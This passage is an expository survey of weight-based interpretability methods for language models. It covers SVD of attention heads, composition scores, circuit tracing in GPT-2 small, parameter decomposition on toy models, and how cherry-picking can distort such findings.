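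They tested the high-scoring components by setting one singular value at a time to zero and measuring the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing an inhibition head's dominant component generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although removing head 7.3's had little effect. In another experiment, they kept only one component in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to about 0.3 when they kept the dominant components, and to 0.04 when they kept the components with the largest singular values, so reading only each head's top singular vector would have missed this mechanism.

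To find out what the signal contains, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its dominant write direction. A large positive multiple moved the mover head's attention towards one position, and a large negative multiple moved it towards the other, regardless of which name was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names, so the direction must encode position, roughly "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second".

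Experiments like this can mislead, because editing a direction can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore also copied the values along the inhibition directions from one prompt into a slightly different one. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and switched its answer in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work had scored −8% and 0% on these measures, while a direction trained for the task had scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The directions from the weights came fairly close to the trained one, which is good evidence that the model normally uses them for this task.

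### A subspace for positions in a list

On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were most active in lists and in other places where the model should avoid repeating something. Merullo and colleagues built the Laundry List task to test them on lists. Each prompt names $N$ objects to buy, then names all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does worse as the list gets longer and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct.

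Changing one direction could only move the mover head's attention to the first or last object, so Merullo and colleagues varied three at once, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and apparently 8.10 (they write the third as "8.6.10", which looks like a slip). They tried 21 values along each axis, or 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. The three-dimensional space divided into regions, each corresponding to one position in the list of objects. The regions became narrower as objects were added, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

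They then fixed the three components at a point in the region for the correct object's position. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The experiment shows that the subspace influences which object the model retrieves, but it isn't the only limit, because the model still failed on about half of the eight-object lists when given the right position. The intervention is not a better way for the model to solve the task, because the researchers had to look up the answer's position before choosing the point.

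Merullo and colleagues suggest that crowding in this space explains part of the model's trouble with long lists. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, though more slowly. It is not yet known whether they use the same mechanism. In Pythia-160m, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, experiments on prompts identified one inhibition head, and a single component again carried most of its signal.

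### Searching for circuits in the weights

The most ambitious claim in *Talking Heads* is that composition scores can recover nearly the whole IOI circuit without running the model. Merullo and colleagues start with component 7.9.6 and look for heads with high scores to or from it. Known members of the circuit stand out in the plots, at least by eye, and much more clearly than with whole-matrix scores. But they already knew from earlier experiments on prompts where to start and which heads to look for.

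Searching for unknown connections is a fairer test. The researchers looked for components that score highly with the mover head's QK matrix and found four heads that nobody had previously linked to copying. The highest-scoring component belonged to head 8.3. They wrote 84 pairs of contexts, each with one context where a noun was a natural object of a later verb and one where it was not. The head attended much more strongly to "pork" from "eating" than from "drinking". They then added a large multiple of its write direction to the residual stream, expecting the mover head to attend more to the same tokens. The average effect was slight and the individual results were inconsistent. They had used the weights to find a head with an intelligible attention pattern, but it is still unclear what its link to the mover head does.

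Rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use, also cause a problem for query and key scores. They rotate queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions, so no single QK matrix describes the head at every distance. Merullo and colleagues did not solve this problem.

### Tracing why a head attended

Composition scores rank connections that a model could use on some input. One can instead start with a connection that is in use, such as a head attending from "to" to "Mary" on a particular prompt, and work backwards. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, do this with the SVD of the QK matrix. Ignoring biases, the attention score splits into

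$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here, both sets of singular vectors read from the residual stream. A term is large only if the attending token has a substantial component along $u_k$ and the token it attends to has a substantial component along $v_k$.

Franco and Crovella hypothesised that a few of the 64 terms account for most of the score. On a given prompt, they discard the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less and keep the rest, usually 20 or fewer and often just two or three. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote along the kept directions:

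$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o$$

Here $S$ is the set of kept terms and $o$ is what the earlier head added to the attending token. The same formula with $v_k$ applies to the other token. Repeating this step from head to head gives a graph of the circuit using a single run of the model.

They tested the method on 256 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, following only heads that placed more than half their attention on one token and leaving out the MLPs. The traces usually led back to a small set of heads, which generally included those already known to be involved. Intervening on the traced connections generally affected the model's performance. This effect is stronger evidence than the small number of terms, because the selection rule would keep few terms even from noise. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution, and their sum were one standard deviation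 above zero, the rule would keep only four or five.

Franco and Crovella use QK singular vectors as a filter that removes the parts of the residual stream that contributed nothing to a particular attention score, so the vectors do not need to have readable word lists. Millidge and Black had instead projected QK singular vectors onto words and found few themes.

### From scores to attention weights

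Their next paper, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025), chooses signals by their causal effect. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. They also report a surprising degree of coordination among heads.

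The softmax makes attention difficult to work with because a token's weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The summary slide *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* replaces the softmax with "relative attention", which measures how much a head prefers one token over the average of the others. Relative attention is easier to work with because it is linear in the scores, but it can make a signal look important when the signal barely changes the attention weight. Suppose the chosen token scores 5 and its two competitors score 4 and −10. The softmax gives the chosen token a weight of 0.73, and its relative attention is 8. If a signal lowers the last score from −10 to −20, relative attention rises to 13, but the softmax weight hardly changes.

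In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore work with the softmax weight itself. They also treat each pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a separate candidate signal, which gives about 7,500 candidates on each side for a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. They rank the candidates with integrated gradients, the method used in the LIB experiments, and remove them in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Most of the signals they kept involve only one singular direction. The new method handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors, so each head has one QK matrix.

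The resulting circuits are much smaller. These are the averages for IOI prompts:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, 2026 method | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Size alone does not make the new circuits more accurate. The method guarantees that removing the signals lowers the attention weight enough, but not that it affects the model's answer. In separate ablations, removing selected signals often affected IOI performance, while barely changing the direction and length of the residual vectors.

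A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from the texts that activated it most, and a second step tested whether a judge model matched the description to those texts more often than to random ones. With a 5% limit on false discoveries, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The signals, more than 13,000 in GPT-2 alone, came from a random sample of 100 IOI prompts and were not chosen for their clarity. But the test is lenient, since Franco and colleagues intend it to separate signal from noise, and a description can pass while missing much of what a signal does. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features in earlier work.

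The traces also show that one task can have several circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups depending on which name came first, while in Pythia they varied with the wording of the prompt. When the recipient was the second name, several GPT-2 heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at the last token, and the mover head matched the two. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that the inhibition heads encode position. When the recipient came first, the mover head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A circuit averaged over both kinds of prompt would hide this difference.

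A multilingual model mostly used the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals differed by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance. Franco and colleagues call this suggestive because it rests on only six pairs of languages. Their method can also trace a signal back to an MLP, but not to what caused the MLP to write it.

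### Learning which directions to keep

Ahmad and colleagues select directions by training instead of tracing. They take the SVD of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and give each singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For the OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}\left(m_k\,x + (1 - m_k)\,x'\right)$$

where $x$ comes from the original prompt and $x'$ from a slightly altered prompt that calls for a different answer. The QK matrices have no second term. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the mask to minimise

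$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p \,\|\, p_m\right) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is zero when they are identical. The second term pushes mask values towards zero.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Same answer as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 77% |
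| Gendered pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 86% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact of this pruning as minimal. That is reasonable for the pronoun task, but on IOI the masked model lost nine percentage points of accuracy. On the greater-than task, which asks for a number larger than one in the prompt, it gave a different answer from the original model two thirds of the time. Many answers to such a prompt are correct, so a different answer isn't necessarily wrong, but the masked model doesn't faithfully reproduce the original.

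The model has about 37,000 singular directions, so 8.7% of them would still be more than 3,000. Except in the QK matrices, the other directions also stay active, with values from a nearly identical prompt. The result therefore shows that a small share of directions can carry most of the difference between two similar prompts, but not that they could do the task alone. The selection is still informative, because the learned masks gave much lower KL divergence than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or choosing them at random.

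Ahmad and colleagues describe directions with distinct roles within head 9.6, another mover head. One has an average value of 3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words. Another has high values on names, often higher at the first mention, and the top direction responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. These descriptions are plausible, but the mask shows only that a direction matters for the task, not which later component reads it. They acknowledge that treating each matrix separately can hide interactions between components, and that their method does not fully establish each direction's causal role.

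### What the weights alone leave out

None of these studies explains a model's behaviour from its weights alone, though they differ in where the prompts come in.

| Study | From weights alone | Needs prompts | Role of a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Composition scores | Checking what the linked heads do | None |
| Merullo and colleagues | SVD, scores for single components | Ablations and list experiments | Chooses the heads and starting component |
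| Franco and Crovella, 2024 | SVD of QK matrices | Choosing directions, tracing heads | Checks the traces |
| Franco and Crovella, 2025 | SVD of QK matrices | Finding causal signals | Checks the traces |
| Franco and colleagues | SVD of QK matrices | Finding and describing signals | Checks the traces |
| Ahmad and colleagues | SVD of all matrices | Training the mask on paired prompts | Provides a comparison |

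Prompts matter because a strong link in the weights may have no effect on a given text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from a method that splits query and key matrices into learned subcomponents. One query subcomponent activates on verbs such as "is" and "are", but has no causal importance on some of them. It can affect attention only when a key subcomponent that matches it strongly in the weights is active on an earlier token. The match can be checked from the weights, but whether the key subcomponent is active depends on the text.

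*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, raises the more serious objection that some strong links do nothing useful on any text. The researchers took a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and trained a transcoder, a sparse replacement for the MLP, with 4,096 learned features. They then multiplied out the weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. These all pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so connections that the model needs can create others that it doesn't. The researchers call the unneeded ones interference weights.

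They measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, estimated as a KL divergence. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths usually outweigh it.

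Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so a weight's size was not a reliable guide to its function. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, though, the largest weights pointed to Chinese characters and were helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (about 1% higher perplexity), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats (about 10%). Even so, the helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters.

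Linking singular vectors has the same basic problem, because a composition score measures how well two directions line up regardless of whether the earlier direction is active when the later head could use it. The directions are also still crowded, since the OV matrices of GPT-2 small together have twelve times as many write directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Directions from different heads must therefore overlap. A singular vector may also mix several features, so one link between singular vectors could combine helpful and harmful connections.

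Another example in the note shows that a link can be strong and active but explain little. One feature responds to line breaks, but its largest input weights come from token positions. The position signal also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant offset. Either path would look important by itself. The same could happen between two heads, because a composition score measures only the direct path and ignores what other components add or remove along the way.

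The percentages do not carry over to the links in *Talking Heads*, because they come from a one-layer model without normalisation and describe links between tokens, learned features and outputs. The links in *Talking Heads* also stand out more than the weight from "IN" to "utions", which was the largest of thousands in a roughly bell-shaped distribution, where one weight has to be the largest. A component five standard deviations above its head's average is harder to dismiss as a by-product of crowding, although the chance of a coincidence grows with the number of pairs examined. To estimate how many high-scoring links are interference, one would have to remove a random sample of them and measure the loss on ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues instead removed components of heads already known to matter, and measured the effect on one task.

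## Tests on small models whose features are known

A singular vector can have a sensible word list, or feed a later head, and still point well away from any feature's direction. Researchers can't measure this error in a language model because they don't know its true feature directions. In a small network trained on artificial features, they can read the true directions off the weights and compare them with the ones a method finds.

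### When a singular vector equals a feature

Suppose that a matrix reads one feature along $w_1 = (1, 0)$ with gain 3 and another along $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with gain 1, and writes the two readings to perpendicular outputs. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\top}W = \begin{pmatrix} 9.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading read vector is the eigenvector of $W^{\top}W$ with the larger eigenvalue. Its angle $\theta$ from the first axis satisfies

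$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.48}{9.36 - 0.64} \approx 0.110$$

which gives $\theta \approx 3.1$ degrees. Feature 1 lies on the axis, so the SVD finds it almost exactly. The other read vector has to be perpendicular to the leading one, at 93.1 degrees. Feature 2 lies at 53.1 degrees, so this vector misses it by 40 degrees.

The features are 53 degrees apart and the singular vectors are 90 degrees apart, so the two errors must add up to at least 37 degrees. How the error is divided between the features depends on the gains. With equal gains, the read vectors would lie along the sum and the difference of the features, as in the equal-variance example, and miss by 27 and 63 degrees. Every read vector can match a feature only if the features are perpendicular, the matrix writes them to perpendicular outputs, and the gains all differ.

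The match is best for a direction with a much larger gain than the others. This is a problem for the work on GPT-2 small, because the inhibition signals that Merullo and colleagues found there did not lie in the heads' top singular directions.

### A toy model with an attention head

Training might arrange the features so that the problem goes away. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on the small ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which squeezes $N$ features into $D$ dimensions and reconstructs them. They added one attention head, which compares a query vector $r$ with several key vectors $s$. Each vector is a sum of features, and the head gives each pair the score $r^{\top} W_{QK}\, s$. The researchers decide which features the head should match by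 filling in a table $T$ of target scores:

$$\ell(r, s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)}$$

If $T_{01} = 1$ and every other entry is 0, the head should attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together to minimise the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the attention error. Alignment is the absolute cosine similarity between a feature's direction and a singular vector of $W_{QK}$, where 1 means they lie on the same line.

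Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. With a head that had to match features 0 and 1, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value, whose query-side vector pointed along feature 0 and whose key-side vector pointed along feature 1. Both features also became perpendicular to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to match, all 40 features in those pairs aligned with singular vectors.

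During training, the singular vectors tended to turn first and the features then moved into alignment with them, starting with the pairs that had the highest target scores. So the network avoids the 40-degree error by moving its features, which cannot move in a fixed example.

Franco and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time, using four pairs with target scores of 24, 21, 18 and 15. All the cosines stayed above 0.9 as the number of features went from 10 to 30 and the number of keys from 2 to 32. Each average over five random seeds was at least 0.997. Other settings, including $\lambda$, had larger effects. The lowest cosines were 0.32 and 0.62 at the ends of the $\lambda$ range, 0.0625 and 16.

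Alignment also depended on how often the features occurred. It was essentially perfect when each feature was present at least 7% of the time, but only two of the four pairs matched at 3.8%, and only one at 2%. Franco and colleagues explain that such pairs are too rare in the training data for the network to learn. This is a limitation because rare features are the ones a network is most likely to store in superposition.

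The measure itself may cause some of the low scores. When the head had only four dimensions for its four pairs, the middle two pairs scored 0.24. The measure compares each feature only with the singular vector of the same rank, so it would give low scores if two singular vectors had swapped features. In every run with more than one pair, the researchers gave the pairs clearly different target scores. Equal target scores would be a harder test because they could produce equal singular values, and the SVD would then not uniquely determine the individual vectors.

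They also gave a five-dimensional head up to ten pairs. The highest-scoring pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the others shared the vector with the smallest singular value, so the head confused them with one another. Franco and colleagues point out that most singular vectors still correspond to one feature. But if four of the five vectors each correspond to one of ten pairs, the other six pairs have no vector of their own, so someone who inspects the vectors will get a better impression than someone who starts from the features.

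### What the theorems require

The paper also proves when alignment should occur. The main theorems hold the feature directions fixed and consider a head that must match one query feature $x_1$ with one key feature $y_1$. The target is a head that detects each feature while correcting for its overlap with the others. Franco and colleagues prove that training has a unique optimum, equal to this target:

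$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,\left(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\right)\left(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\right)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same sum for the key features. The head's singular vectors therefore point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, which need not be the directions of the features.

For the two features at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ is $(1, -0.75)$. This row, which isolated $f_1$ in the linear autoencoder example, lies 37 degrees from the feature it detects. So a singular vector can be the right direction for reading a feature but a poor estimate of the direction in which the model stores it.

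The difference disappears when the features spread evenly in all directions, so that $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity. Features can meet this condition even if they overlap. For example, three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another give $\Sigma_X = 1.5\,I$, and the theorem then predicts exact alignment. The toy network without the head spreads its features this way because that keeps the reconstruction error low.

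A further theorem covers features that are only roughly even. Let $e$ be the largest relative deviation of $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ from a multiple of the identity. The angle $\phi$ between a feature and its singular vector then satisfies

$$\sin\phi < \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}, \qquad \tau = 4e^2 + 4e$$

provided that $\tau$ is below 1. A deviation of 5% guarantees an angle of at most about 15 degrees, and above roughly 11% the bound allows any angle at all. By the random-matrix formula used earlier for singular values, features pointing in random directions would meet the 11% condition only if there were more than 300 of them per dimension. The true angle may be much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem gives little reassurance about a language model unless its features are remarkably even.

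The last theorem allows features to move. It assumes one pair of features already aligns with the head's singular vectors and proves that a second pair will become perpendicular to it, as long as this does not worsen the attention. The proof relies on an explicit penalty for overlap and on a target matrix whose directions are already perpendicular. Language models train only to predict tokens, so they may not be under the same pressure.

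### Looking for alignment in language models

Since nobody can compute these cosines for GPT-2, Franco and colleagues look for a consequence of alignment that they can observe, which they call sparse attention decomposition. If each feature has its own singular direction and the tokens contain only a few relevant features, only a few of the terms that make up the head's score should be large. They apply this idea to relative attention and measure the sparsity of its terms $c_1, \dots, c_n$ with

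$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2}$$

$S$ is 1 when all $n$ terms have equal size and $1/n$ when only one is non-zero. Each term is the product of two readings and a singular value. If the readings were independent normal noise and the singular values were equal, $S$ would be about 0.41.

In the toy model, the terms were sparsest when one relevant feature pair was present, less sparse with two, and much less sparse with none. Terms were also larger when the matching features were stronger. Franco and colleagues then ran saved checkpoints of Pythia-160M on one IOI prompt and examined 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. On average, the heads' terms became sparser during training, although some heads showed the effect only weakly.

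As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the increase in sparsity disappeared. The largest terms also often came from small singular values. So a few dominant singular values cannot explain the increase, and the SVD directions must have some special relation to the activations.

They also counted how many terms it takes to reach the full relative attention. The count was typically one to four for the Pythia heads and small for most of the GPT-2 heads they tested. This is weaker evidence than the rotation because, as with Franco and Crovella's earlier selection rule, the count can be low even for random terms, since positive and negative terms cancel.

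But sparsity does not show that a singular vector points along a feature. In the two-feature example, the best head has only one non-zero singular value, so its score always has a single term, even though the singular vector is 37 degrees from the feature. Franco and colleagues also raise the possibility that some singular vectors follow directions that many features share. Their paper does not directly examine features in real models, and relies on earlier studies for evidence that individual singular directions are interpretable and affect the model's answers.

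### Parts that need not be perpendicular

Parameter decomposition drops the requirement that caused the trouble, that the parts be perpendicular. Without it, a matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, and there can be more parts than dimensions. Parameter decomposition chooses among these splits by how the network uses its weights. The parts must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

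The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each of its parts is a full set of weights for the whole network. On every input, APD uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, keeps the top $k$ and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalises parts whose matrices have high rank. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list APD's drawbacks in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every part takes as much memory as the network. The results depend heavily on $k$, and nobody knows the right value in advance for a real model. Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

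Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each matrix separately into rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

For each part, a small neural network takes the reading $v_c^{\top}a$, where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, and predicts the part's causal importance $g_c(x)$. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the part on input $x$ without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that one cannot. During training, SPD multiplies each part by a random number

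$$m_c = g_c(x) + \left(1 - g_c(x)\right) r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1)$$

and requires the network's output to stay the same. A part with importance 1 always stays whole, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. A penalty $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$ pushes the importances towards zero, so a part keeps a high value only if random shrinking would damage the output. The random amounts matter when two parts cancel each other. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but shrinking them by different amounts would not, so SPD cannot treat them as unimportant.

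The unequal-gain matrix shows what this changes. Suppose that each input contains only one of the two features. Then the best split is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The part that reads along $(0, 1.25)$ gives zero for the input $w_1$, and the part that reads along $(1, -0.75)$ gives zero for $w_2$, so each input needs only one part. With the SVD, $w_2$ needs both parts because neither read vector is perpendicular to it. If the features always occurred together, however, every input would need two parts under any split, and SPD would not favor this one.

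### What parameter decomposition recovered

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied SPD to the toy model of superposition, where the correct answer is one part for each column of the weight matrix. The model has five features in two dimensions, so the SVD can return only two directions. SPD used five of its 20 available parts and left the rest close to zero. The table compares the recovered columns with the true ones.

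| Toy model | Average cosine similarity | Average length, recovered / true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's columns were about 10% too short on the models without an identity matrix in the middle of the network, and APD failed on the models with one. The identity matrix tests whether a method keeps adding finer parts. A sparse replacement for such a layer can always add latents for more specific inputs. SPD's parts have to add up to the original matrix, and SPD used only as many parts as the matrix has dimensions. Nearly every input needs all of these parts, so their individual directions have no meaning.

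*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used another parameter method to recover a known structure in a toy model. It reports ten subnetworks that each corresponded strongly to one input feature.

The next test was compressed computation, a toy model that must output $x_i + \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of its 100 inputs using 50 ReLU neurons. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per input, each spread over many neurons. It split the output matrix, which reads from the neurons, into 50 parts that behaved as one block. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per input.

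Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right about the output matrix and that APD used a bad value of $k$, but they did not know the correct answer beforehand. SPD also gave roughly one part per input when they set the importance penalty too high. They had good reason to reject that setting, because SPD then reproduced the network's output less well. But this is still a weaker test than the toy model of superposition, because they relied partly on the method being tested to decide what the right answer was.

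Bushnaq and colleagues then spread the neurons over two and three layers. SPD again found a part for each input, now with pieces in several layers, while APD struggled with more than two layers. In the two-layer model, the recovered contributions were systematically a little too large, and the researchers did not understand why. They also grouped the pieces themselves, which is easy only when the answer is already known.

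### Did the toy model compute what it seemed to?

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) argues that the network in compressed computation does something other than compute in superposition, which would mean computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The evidence for superposition was the network's low error. An active input is uniform between −1 and 1, so ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6. A network that computes half the functions perfectly and ignores the rest would average 1/12, or 0.083, and the trained network has a lower error than that.

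The critics traced this advantage to the residual connection. The model stores its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, given by the rows of a matrix $W_E$, and reads them out with $W_E^{\top}$. The directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection returns each input mixed with a little of the others. The neurons have to correct this as well as compute the ReLUs, which makes their real target

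$$\operatorname{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^{\top}$$

When the researchers removed $M$, the trained network's loss no longer fell below 0.083. When they added random mixing back and increased its size, the loss at first fell almost in proportion, then rose when the mixing was large. A random symmetric $M$ gave almost the same results as the original.

The original developers of the model suspected that the residual connection only helped training. To test this, the critics trained a network with the mixing, then switched it to the clean task and continued training. The loss immediately rose to 0.083 or higher. This is strong evidence against the training explanation, because the solution that the mixing had supposedly helped the network find did not work on the clean task.

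The extra mixing makes the task easier, possibly because the neurons approximate $M$ plus a multiple of the identity, as the critics suggest. Since $\operatorname{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, the linear part of the target is $(\tfrac{1}{2}I + M)x$. Fifty neurons can represent about 50 directions of it. Along a direction where $M$ has eigenvalue −0.3, the linear part has size 0.2 instead of 0.5, so leaving that direction out gives a squared error of 0.04 instead of 0.25. The network therefore does best to keep the directions with positive eigenvalues, and the critics found that its neurons mostly read from and write to that 50-dimensional space. Weights that they built from $M$ alone also beat 0.083, but did not match the trained network. They acknowledge that they have not fully explained the model, which is why the title includes "probably".

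The critique removes the reason for treating this result as a success on computation in superposition. It also makes the expected answer less certain, because one part per input is a less obvious description of a network that is partly copying a mixing matrix. It does not show that SPD described the weights wrongly, since SPD's parts closely matched the network's neuron contributions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not dispute the critique, and refer readers to it in a footnote for further discussion of how the model works.

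One commenter on the critique proposed a loss that penalises large errors more. With squared error, one error of 1 and two errors of 0.7 give nearly the same total, 1 and 0.98. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.48, which favours computing every function roughly over ignoring half of them. In July 2026, other researchers reported that a version without the residual connection, trained on the fourth power of the error, probably does compute in superposition. That version would be a fairer test for parameter decomposition.

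### From toy models to a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a successor to SPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Earlier work had used SPD on a single layer of GPT-2 small. Random shrinking rarely finds the most damaging combination of parts, so the new method also uses gradients to search for it and trains the decomposition to withstand it. The method also penalises parts that are important too often. Without this penalty, one part sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when its reading was positive and the other when it was negative.

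The researchers allowed 38,912 parts across 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. Processing a token required 205 of them on average. Each matrix has rank at most 768, so the SVD would give up to 18,432 parts in total. The method allows more parts than dimensions, but the average matrix had fewer, although individual matrices may have had more.

The loss was 2.72 with all the parts in place, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It rose to 2.84 with random shrinking and to 2.94 with only the parts of non-zero importance. A loss of 2.94 means about 26% higher perplexity than the original model's, and the original model had reached that loss after 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also fails under a determined search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that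 complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but some combinations of the parts labelled unimportant are not safe to remove.

They also compared the method with transcoders. When each method used its usual training objective, parameter decomposition gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they matched the objectives, although parameter decomposition was more robust to differences between evaluation and training. Unlike the cosines for the toy models, these measurements can't show whether the parts are the right ones.

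A success on a toy model shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. The SVD of an attention head assumes that features are spread evenly or can move, and that pairs of features matter to clearly different degrees. Parameter decomposition assumes that most inputs do not need any given part. A language model may not meet these conditions. One reason for caution is that the Local Interaction Basis did better on toy models than on GPT-2 small.

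## How cherry-picking enters these explanations

Before publishing an explanation, researchers choose a model, random seed, layer, head, direction, basis, and tuning parameters. They also choose which tokens or texts to display and a story that fits the result. Some of these choices are unavoidable, and whether they mislead depends on how much the researchers tell readers about them.

Readers know that a disclosed illustration is better than average, as when Bushnaq and colleagues labelled their tidiest modular-addition graph as cherry-picked. If the selection is undisclosed, they see the best examples and have no reason to doubt that these are typical. A search without correction is harder to spot. Researchers may describe everything they did and still give the best result too much weight, because they haven't asked how good the best of so many candidates would look if all of them were meaningless.

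### The model, the seed and the task

An experiment by Dar and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the random seed. They took activations from GPT-2 medium, translated them through the shared vocabulary, and fed them into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In 3 of 11 runs with different seeds, the combined model reached about 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. They reported all 11 runs, but if they had tried three seeds and reported only the best, they would have had about a 60% chance of presenting the method as a success.

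The choice of task can have a similar effect on a whole field. Merullo, Franco, Ahmad and their colleagues all tested their methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, whose circuit was already known. This makes the methods easier to compare. But if IOI has an unusually tidy mechanism, all the methods will look better than they would on other tasks, even though no group selected its results.

### The charge against Dar and colleagues

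When Millidge and Black introduced their work on singular vectors, they wrote that anyone who plays with Dar and colleagues' code will quickly see that the headline results are "quite cherrypicked". Millidge and Black claimed that their own results were highly interpretable "without cherrypicking".

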